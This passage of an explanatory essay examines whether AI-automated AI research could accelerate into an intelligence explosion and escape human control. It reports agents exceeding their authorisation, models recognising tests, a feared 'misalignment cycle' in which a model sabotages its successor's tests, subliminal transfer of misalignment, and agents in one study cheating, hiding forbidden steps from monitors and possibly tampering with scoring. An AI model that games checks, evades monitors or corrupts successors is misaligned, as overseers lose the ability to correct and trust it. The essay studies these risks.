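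Money for such spending has also been growing faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. On a logarithmic scale, the 2026 rate is 1.8 times the 2024 rate, close to the change METR found in Anthropic's scores. AI progress and the money behind it therefore sped up during roughly the same period, though this doesn't show that revenue caused the faster progress. Part of the rise in revenue growth reflects Anthropic's growing share of the total, because its revenue had long been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's only three- to fourfold.

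Progress can also speed up because of a new method. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated since 2023. The cause was apparently reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People could have achieved this acceleration without help from AI, so faster progress alone is not evidence of a stronger loop.

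Commercial interests are another reason for doubt. Anthropic invited METR while preparing for what could be the largest stock-market listing ever, and investors may like a company whose product speeds up its own development. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to models and computing credits. Anthropic also controlled which evidence the public could see.

However, a wish to impress investors doesn't explain everything. METR thought Anthropic's public estimate in August was too low, and a high estimate also makes regulation more likely and brings the company closer to its own safety threshold. McCandlish says the work with METR began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating. The company's interests are a good reason to want the missing evidence, but they don't show whether the published figures are too high or too low.

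### Why twice as fast is not self-sustaining

Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't depend on growth in outside inputs such as computers and money. METR measured how fast Anthropic improved while it was gaining both of these as well as better AI, so the result doesn't show how fast the company would have improved with better AI alone.

A doubling of the growth rate can also fade. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5 in the growth model for research, so that r is 1, and that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. A new AI tool then makes research effort four times as large, once, on top of its usual growth. Because 4^0.5 = 2, the growth rate of efficiency immediately doubles. But as efficiency rises above its old path, further improvements become harder to find. After one year the growth rate is only 1.4 times the old one, and after two years 1.2 times. In the long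 run, algorithms are four times as efficient as they would have been without the tool, but progress returns to its original rate.

Anthropic's record looks more like the result of a series of such boosts than a single one, with each new model helping researchers more than the last. Its faster pace has lasted about a year, and some growth rates may still be rising. But each new model was also trained with more computing power than its predecessor, so the boosts may depend on growth in computing power. If that growth stopped, they could become too small to offset the increasing difficulty of further progress.

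The trend in scores can't settle the question yet either. Rodriguez describes scores whose rate of increase suddenly about doubled around October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8 times). In a self-sustaining process, the rate would keep increasing. With one year of data and such a wide interval, the two patterns are hard to tell apart.

### Data that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence about the size of x, the quantity that matters most. They suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises people's productivity. For example, a company could give half its research teams a new model for a month while the others kept the old one. If the new model scored 3 ECI points higher and its teams completed 60% more research, x would be about 16%, just above the threshold. The trial would have to measure completed research, not lines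 of code, and both groups would need the same computing power for experiments.

Researchers would also need a better estimate of r. Companies could help by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024, how many researchers they employ, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues would also like to know what share of technical advances AI produces, since a count of autonomous discoveries is more informative about the loop than the share of code AI writes.

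A cheap survey could help show how far AI labour can replace other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Suppose a manager answers 20%, 40% and 100%. If the two separate gains were independent, they would combine to only 68% (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68), so a combined gain of 100% would mean that researchers and computing power depend on each other. Adding AI researchers without more computers would then bring smaller and smaller gains. If doubling the researchers alone nearly doubled progress, the loop could go much further on the computers a company already has.

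## What would slow or stop the loop, and how far could it go first?

If AI does 90% of the work in research instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes ten times as fast and can't become any faster. A project that used to take 100 days still takes 10. The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

where a is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times as fast that share becomes. With a = 0.9, the whole goes 5.3 times as fast when s is 10, and 9.2 times as fast when s is 100. Beyond that, even enormous improvements in what AI already does make hardly any difference. But if AI also takes over nine tenths of the remaining work, the limit rises from 10 to 100.

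Most limits on the loop arise because some part of the process doesn't speed up with the rest. The size of the burst of progress depends on how much the slow part allows, and on whether AI can find a way around it.

### Work that only people can do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this kind of bottleneck into a growth model. He objects that the usual models let quantity replace quality without limit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

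The numbers of people and computers stay fixed. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the work it could already do, while the human tasks hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and each task gets less. Acceleration sustains itself only if both of these returns exceed 1:

r_E = λη/β  and  r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

λ and β have the same meaning as in the growth model for research. When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others, with 0 meaning that it can't at all.

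How much the bottleneck limits research effort depends heavily on σ. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can move to the other 10%, which then get ten times as much human work. If σ is 0, total research effort can grow at most tenfold, as in the simple example. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, plentiful AI work also partly makes up for scarce human work, so the limit rises to about 370-fold.

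Tadepalli estimated how fast the human-only share shrinks by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long various tasks take people. He puts the capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). He also ran simulations that drew each input from its plausible range. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and the efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

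On these estimates, slow gains in efficiency are a more likely obstacle than tasks AI can't yet do. But the time horizons come from software and research tasks with clear goals, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested failed mainly at judgement. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

### Ideas that can be found only once

Efficiency gains become harder to make (the β in the equations) because each idea can be used up. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and amount of data. They can't make those gains again. Cunningham and colleagues add that some components have little room to improve. If a piece of code already uses half of what a chip can deliver, the best possible version is only twice as fast.

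*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) takes a more expansive view. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper cites a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of the returns to research, r, lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

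Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this rests on limited data and simplified models. Tadepalli estimates a closely related quantity at 1.07, which is so near the threshold that correcting a small error could change the prediction from acceleration to slowdown.

### Experiments need computers

Even if AI replaced every researcher, it would still need computing power to test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They also use an elasticity of substitution, σ, but between labour and computing power instead of between tasks.

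Suppose a company spends equally on researchers and computing power for research. If its computing power stays fixed while its research labour grows without limit, its research effort can grow by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)) when σ is below 1. This maximum is 1.08 for σ = 0.1, 2 for σ = 0.5, and 512 for σ = 0.9. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all, to see how the companies responded when wages rose relative to the price of computing power. If a 1% rise in relative wages leads a company to use more than 1% more computing power per employee, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1. They estimated σ at 2.58, so labour and computing power appeared easy to substitute for each other.

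They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so that each experiment becomes more expensive as models grow. Using the number of such experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without also running more of these large experiments.

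The estimates disagree because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that the price of one large experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as one would expect if it got cheaper and can replace labour. But measured by the price of a large experiment, they were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, so they evidently had no good substitute for it.

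Both estimates are uncertain. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, for the same company and year, experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took only 10%. The error would matter only if the true ratio changed over time. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu priced computing power differently.

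If σ is below 1, growth in research labour alone can't produce an explosion. An explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, and in that case human researchers could have set one off by themselves. But the example above shows that a very large burst is still possible when σ is 0.9.

Smaller experiments are the obvious way around the problem. If results from models a thousandth of the size carry over to the largest ones, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the computing power that one full-size experiment needs. A fixed ratio helps only once, because it raises the number of experiments but doesn't let that number keep growing. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, but they consider the question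 open. METR saw no sign that computing power would seriously hold Anthropic back within a year, but Anthropic's supply was growing at the time.

### Chips, electricity and money

The AI systems doing the research also need computers to run on, but this is unlikely to be the first limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

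AI researchers, experiments and training runs all compete for the same chips. A slowdown in chips could also slow software, because progress in algorithms may depend on growing computing power.

The computing power used for training has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the total supply from AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold. Training can outgrow the supply only by taking a larger share of it. If final training runs now use a tenth of a company's computing power, and both keep growing at these rates, the runs will need all of it in a little over seven years.

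Money sets a similar limit. If spending on AI equals 1% of a country's economic output and triples every year, it reaches 81% after four years, so its growth must slow unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Electricity is another limit. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and chips do 1.4 times as much computation per unit of electricity each year (an invented figure), the chips need about 2.4 times as much electricity every year. An AI system can design a more efficient chip, but someone still has to build the factories and power stations.

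AI could also help pay for and automate that work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Feedback loops through technology and the economy together led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough. Infinite growth isn't a literal prediction, and whether AI will take over tasks that fast is disputed.

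### Data, and work that nobody can mark

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also be unable to demonstrate good work to systems that are better at it than they are.

Developers can replace some training data with exercises that the model writes and a verifier checks. They can also find methods that let a model learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most past progress in algorithms came from such methods. If so, data need not become a bottleneck.

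AI research suits the loop because agents can quickly test many changes to code and training methods. In biology, a result may depend on an experiment that takes weeks and gives an unclear answer. A data shortage would therefore probably make progress uneven, fast in programming, mathematics and AI engineering, and slower elsewhere. It could still stall the loop if models can't learn to choose good research questions from tasks with checkable answers.

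Chan and colleagues argue that even an AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology much outside AI companies, because experiments, supply chains for special materials, and regulation all take time.

### Time that better AI can't save

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord showed that if each new generation takes some minimum time, growth can't become infinite in a finite period. A very large burst is still possible. With four generations a year, annual efficiency growth would be 16-fold if each generation doubled efficiency, and 10,000-fold if each improved it tenfold.

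Developers can shorten the wait by continuing to improve the same model through post-training instead of starting again, and by making training more efficient. But they have to choose how to use each gain in efficiency. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can reach the same capability in six weeks instead of three months, or train for the full three months and get a better model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much the wait would slow the loop.

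Chips take much longer to improve because manufacturing and construction cycles last years. A burst of progress lasting only months would have to run mostly on chips that companies already own or have ordered.

### Ord's ceilings and phases

Even if a company got past all these bottlenecks, progress would eventually reach a ceiling. Ord lists six kinds:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict every chaotic system or win a game in which its opponent has too large an advantage.
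- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expanding to others would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a computer than some other design would.
- **Training data.** The available data may lack a lot of knowledge, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
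- **The starting system.** Limitations of the AI that begins the process may stop it before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might stop far below the limits of intelligence, and that different explosions might stop at different levels. Writers often assume instead that an explosion would continue until it reached those limits.

A ceiling can be hard to detect from below. The standard equation for growth that levels off is

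dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. If K is 1,000 times the starting level, the percentage growth rate has fallen by only about 1% when A has grown tenfold, and by 10% when it has grown a hundredfold. It falls by half only when A is 500 times its original size. Measurements of AI are much too rough to reveal the early slowdown.

Ord combines a ceiling with a minimum generation time and arrives at four phases, a sequence he finds plausible:

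| Phase | What drives it | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human pace | People do the research | Exponential |
| Rising growth rate | AI does more of the work, and each round gets shorter | Faster than exponential |
| Machine pace | AI does all the research, but rounds can't get any shorter | Exponential, at a much higher rate |
| Plateau | The system approaches a ceiling | Slows to a stop |

During the second phase, the growth rate rises quickly at first and then more slowly as rounds approach their minimum length. When the rise slows, progress would be faster than ever and the ceiling could still be far away, but an observer might think progress was nearing its end. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is consistent with either the start of this phase or a series of boosts that later fade.

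A ceiling far above today's systems limits growth without making it safe. In chess, for example, the ceiling is perfect play, but AlphaZero's predecessors had surpassed every human player long before any program came close to that.

### How large could a burst be?

Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how far and how fast the loop could go in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their model starts when AI has fully automated AI research, and assumes that only software improves. The result depends on how much automation immediately speeds up progress, the returns to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They drew values for these from ranges they considered plausible and simulated what followed.

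One estimate, which assumes full automation of AI research, gives about a 60% chance that the burst would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. It gives about a 20% chance that the burst would fit more than ten years of progress into that time. Neither figure is the probability that a burst will happen.

The weakest input is the estimate of how far software is from its limits. The researchers asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become, then had others review the guesses. In reply to a critic, one of the researchers accepted that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulation assumed, and that dramatic explosions deserve more probability. A wider range would presumably also include lower limits, and so more cases where the burst is small.

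### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of an AI-driven speed-up have moved back and forth. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. They kept the earlier date partly because he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. By August 2025, his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work as well as people, was the end of 2029.

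That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. A major reason was that they now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly closer again. METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared in November, as did another update from the group, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

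METR's finding supports the group's original view on one point. AI had apparently made Anthropic's progress much faster well before it could do the research alone, a kind of speed-up that was given less weight in the December model. But nobody yet knows whether the forecast dates were right. The forecast has moved by years in both directions within a short time, so it should have wide error bars.

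In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark gave a probability of more than 60% that AI will be able to do AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, including Clark, report some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. Tom Davidson, who worked on both simulations of explosive growth described above, also co-wrote the paper with Chan. Because the same people contributed to several of these sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent.

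The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more cautious. In a survey from April and May 2026, its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

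These forecasts are about different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028, on some extrapolations |
| Clark | AI could plausibly build its own successor without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

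The AI Futures Project counts coding as automated when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point while people still chose all the research questions. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" also vary. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of advances compressed into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for growth that reaches infinity.

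Different definitions can explain much of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts, since AI could automate AI research long before it outperforms the best lawyers, managers and teachers. But they probably can't explain all of it. If automated research soon produced a decade of general progress in a year, most office work would be automated within twenty years. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2028 but AGI only in 2050 must believe that the burst of progress will be small or limited to fields where computers can check the answers.

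## Why might rapid self-improvement escape human control?

AlphaZero went from playing random moves to outperforming the best chess program in four hours, yet nobody lost control of it. It could only choose moves in a board game, and DeepMind's researchers could stop the training at any time. Conversely, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that people could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. In several incidents in 2026, agents at leading AI companies went beyond what they were authorised to do. Apollo Research classes these incidents as serious but containable losses of control.

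To get from fast progress to lost control, the argument needs further premises:

1. AI systems improve faster than people can check them.
2. People come to rely on AI to judge its successors.
3. A flaw in one generation passes to the next.
4. One developer gets so far ahead that others can't correct its mistakes.
5. Nobody with the power to stop the process does so in time.

A fast-improving system without a serious flaw may need little correction, and a serious flaw matters less if someone finds and fixes it in time. The case for alarm therefore depends on several of these premises being true at once.

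### Why reactors are controllable

Nuclear engineers routinely control a process in which each round sets off the next. If each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of 1.001 neutrons in the next round, power rises by a factor of about 2.7 every 1,000 rounds. In a typical water-cooled reactor, a "prompt" neutron, one released at the moment of fission, takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to cause another fission. If all neutrons were prompt, 1,000 rounds would take a tenth of a second.

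But as in Fermi's pile, about 0.65% of the neutrons come late, on average some 13 seconds after the fission. They raise the average length of a round to about 0.085 seconds, so 1,000 rounds take 85 seconds. This simple estimate is a little high, and a fuller calculation that treats quickly and slowly decaying fission products separately gives about 55 seconds.

If the control rods need ten seconds to take effect, power rises by about 20% in that time. With prompt neutrons alone, it would rise by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so in practice the reactor would destroy itself before the rods took effect. The loop gain is 1.001 in both cases. At a given gain, control depends on how the generation time compares with the operators' reaction time.

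The late neutrons protect the reactor only while the chain reaction depends on them. Above a gain of about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain it on their own. At 1.008, power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in about 0.07 seconds, so raising the gain by less than 1% makes growth almost 800 times as fast.

The self-improvement loop in AI research also includes slow steps, such as months-long training runs and human decisions. These steps would no longer protect against a loss of control if faster ones, such as further training an existing model or changing an agent's software, were enough to keep the loop going.

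Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI research as a loop with a delay. His version of the loop gain, R, compares the extra research productivity an improvement brings with the growing difficulty of further progress. If R is above one, the effect of a small extra improvement grows over time, but its growth rate can't exceed

ln R / τ

where τ is the time before an improvement contributes to the next one. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect takes at least 15 months to grow e-fold. With a delay of two weeks, it could do so in five weeks. At a given R, hiring more researchers or buying more computers can bring the loop closer to this limit, but only a shorter delay can raise the limit itself.

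Burtsev also finds that a loop can cross the threshold before progress visibly speeds up, because growth just above the threshold is slow. A company that waits for visible acceleration may therefore notice the crossing late.

The comparison with a reactor fails in an important way, because an AI system can plan and may behave differently when it detects a test. A reactor's instruments show the neutron count whether or not an operator is watching. According to Apollo Research, models are getting better at recognising tests, and standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. However, AI research does not move in ten-thousandths of a second, as a chain reaction can, and people can still withhold the chips, electricity and long training run that the next model needs.

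### Can checking keep up?

METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's research. Apollo Research estimates that AI capabilities currently double roughly every four months, and at that rate they would grow about 1.5-fold during such an assessment. If they doubled every two weeks, they would grow about 45-fold, and the findings would describe systems that the company had long since replaced.

Ord adds that faster progress could mean a bigger jump from one released model to the next. Society would then have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately capable systems before having to deal with much more capable ones.

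Some kinds of checking can speed up too. Chan and colleagues expect both attack and defence in computer security to move at the speed of AI, so defenders might keep pace. Keeping pace is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while a vaccine has to be made in factories and given in clinics, one person at a time.

People already see very little of what AI agents do. Apollo Research calculates from Anthropic's published figures that automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50. That is at most about one in a million of all records, flagged or not. A random sample of 50 would almost certainly include a fault that occurred in 10% of records, but would have only about a 0.05% chance of including one that occurred in one in 100,000. To find rare faults, people therefore depend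 on the monitors, which are themselves AI systems, to select the right records.

### AI as the judge of its successors

Companies have a strong reason to hand over more of the checking to AI. Apollo Research cites an Anthropic figure that Claude spends about 80% of its working session time waiting for a person's input. Without the waiting, the same sessions could finish in about a fifth of the time. As AI gets faster, each remaining human step causes a larger share of the delay, and a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to remove it.

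People can also lose influence while formally keeping the final decision. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, he argues, people will find it hard to contradict a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one.

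Such an AI might not be impartial. Several experiments have tested whether language models favour their own answers or those of related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2026 paper on medical questions, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing each answer's author changed this only slightly, so hiding the names is a poor safeguard. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle pictures as well as text, found that one judge tended to favour its own successors.

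Not every judge favours its own model family, though. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often judges chose feedback by smaller models from their own family with how often other judges chose it. Two judges chose their own family's feedback more often than other judges did, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a third chose it 2.8 points less often. Some apparent favouritism may also be sound judgement, because a model's own answer is sometimes the best one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes attempts to separate the two and cites a finding that judges favour models that work similarly to themselves.

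A bias of a few points would rarely hide an obvious danger. Shared blind spots could be much worse, and these studies of preference hardly measure them. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of serious flaws. All three would miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but that may rise to 10% if they learned from the same data and overlook the same things. Adding more copies of the judge wouldn't catch the flaws they all miss.

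### How one generation's flaws reach the next

A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research warns of a "misalignment cycle", in which such a system influences its successor's training or sabotages its tests, so that the successor is also misaligned, and more capable. This chain of events has not been observed. But flaws can also pass from model to model without any system planning it, and researchers have tested this.

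In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. This training data included neither the instruction nor any mention of cats, but the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. This effect is called subliminal learning.

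In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on ordinary sentences that a teacher model had only rephrased. The students became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer the teacher's favourite animal, and the preference could pass to them even through sentences that expressed dislike of that animal. Someone checking the training data for unwanted opinions would not have found this preference.

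Models can also pass on traits worse than a fondness for animals. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and Nayak, 2026) found that student models inherited a teacher model's misalignment through seemingly harmless data. The transfer was stronger when the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supervised them than when the student imitated the teacher's text. Having a new model write its own training examples therefore does not prevent the transfer if the old model supervises them.

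Nief, Fu and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the effect is robust in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). In one of their experiments, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they tested the same kind of student with opening instructions that differed from those used in training, the share never passed 20%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's numbers instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. They tested small open models. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in larger OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service adjusts them.

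All these experiments follow a flaw through a single step, from teacher to student. For a flaw to grow over many generations, each model would have to end up with more of it than its teacher had, even after training and testing removed some. After five generations, a flaw that shrank by 20% at each step would be about a third as severe as it was at the start, while one that grew by 20% would be about two and a half times as severe. None of these studies measured the change per step across a series of leading models, so they show that a model can inherit a flaw but not that the flaw grows with each generation.

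### A growing lead and the power to stop

A three-month lead makes a company's systems about 19% more capable than its closest rival's if capabilities double every year, but eight times as capable if they double every month. With a gap that large, outsiders might be unable to test the leader's systems properly or defend themselves against them. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive military advantage, and that rivals who feared this might act first. They also point out that technology spreads, which could narrow the gap, and that AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general.

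The spread of ideas creates a risk of its own in Burtsev's model. Suppose two companies each have a loop gain of 0.7, and each one's improvements also help the other with a strength of 0.4. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have a gain of 1.1, which is enough to sustain it. An inspector who examined only one company would conclude that its loop fades. The example is also encouraging, because if one company stopped, the other's gain would fall back to 0.7, which is too low to sustain the process.

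For now, people can still stop the process. Apollo Research reports that people still set the general direction of research and make the major decisions about training and release. The Indian Express, citing METR's assessment, reports the same of Anthropic's research. Some companies have already used this power by pausing parts of their work after the incidents of 2026.

People could fail to stop rapid self-improvement in time even if they have the means to. They may not know that they need to, since governments see mostly what companies choose to report. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. METR later measured roughly such a speed-up. People may also fear that stopping would give a competitor a lasting advantage.

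People may also not understand what they are deciding about. Conitzer imagines asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a preference about dinner, but it can't give useful advice on the move, however sincerely its owner asks. He is unsure whether self-improving AI would ever leave people that far behind, and he complains that hardly anyone has worked out how to tell.

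### What is the "self" that improves?

Salvaggio objects that talk of self-improvement doesn't specify what the "self" is. Today's agents are many copies of the same trained model, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. To automate a task, a company also needs a signal that can replace human judgement about that task, and a signal that works for code may not exist for choosing a research question. The strongest form of the objection is that the "self" is a whole company, including its engineers, testers and suppliers, and that a process that depends on all these people can't simply escape their control.

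Burtsev's model also includes people in the system, but the loop can still pass the threshold if they evaluate and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. People can also take part in the loop without controlling it. An engineer who approves every change without understanding it, for example, has no influence on where the loop goes. Salvaggio's objection does point to a real safeguard, because people can refuse to do work the loop needs, but this safeguard weakens with every task that AI takes over.

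Bentley objects in Live Science that self-improving computer systems have existed for decades and none has become uncontrollable. Examples include reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps the best. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved by playing itself in the 1950s, but it never did anything except play checkers.

These older systems improved within a method that people had fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this bounded self-refinement and distinguishes it from open-ended self-improvement. Samuel's program could not redesign its own learning method, so its harmless record is weak evidence about the safety of systems that can. However, the survey also describes bounded refinement as the kind already in industrial use, so Bentley's point is a good answer to the claim that every self-improvement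 loop in today's products is the start of a runaway process.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions the usual assumption that a capable system with a goal will try to make itself more capable. An AI that can't be sure its successor will keep its goals faces the same problem as its developers, so it might have its own reason to avoid self-improvement. But this offers little protection while people order the improvements.

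### Can AI speed up safety research as well?

If AI makes research faster, it could also speed up the search for ways to check and correct AI. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that every leading AI company already relies on AI to monitor agents, strengthen computer security and study how models work. He thinks safety would become much harder, perhaps impossible, without such tools. But he opposes letting AI control the development of its successors.

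The best evidence for this view comes from an August 2026 study. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault at once:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, and proposed a training method.
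2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent an explanation afterwards.
3. AI monitors compared the paper with the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the new model on three to five tests of the fault and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

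The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

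In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test of all ten faults, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. A weaker model can evidently help correct a stronger one, at least for faults that people have already described and can measure. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, and the ten faults are far from a complete test of safety.

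Monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a winning method. The monitor also ran on Opus 4.8, so the count includes only cheating that this model could recognise. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

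The study describes two further problems. Nobody can build a test for a fault that has not yet appeared, so the agents would have no score to improve. Faults that show up only during days of independent work would need long, expensive experiments. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Bowkis and colleagues, whom the study cites, argue that automated safety research is most dangerous on questions where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

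Conitzer thinks AI should help with safety research but sees a contradiction in automating all of it, because building the automated researcher would be the last safety work people did. If they got it wrong, they would be relying on a flawed system to find its own flaws. He considers automated safety research better than none if companies go ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

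## Can people limit the pace on purpose?

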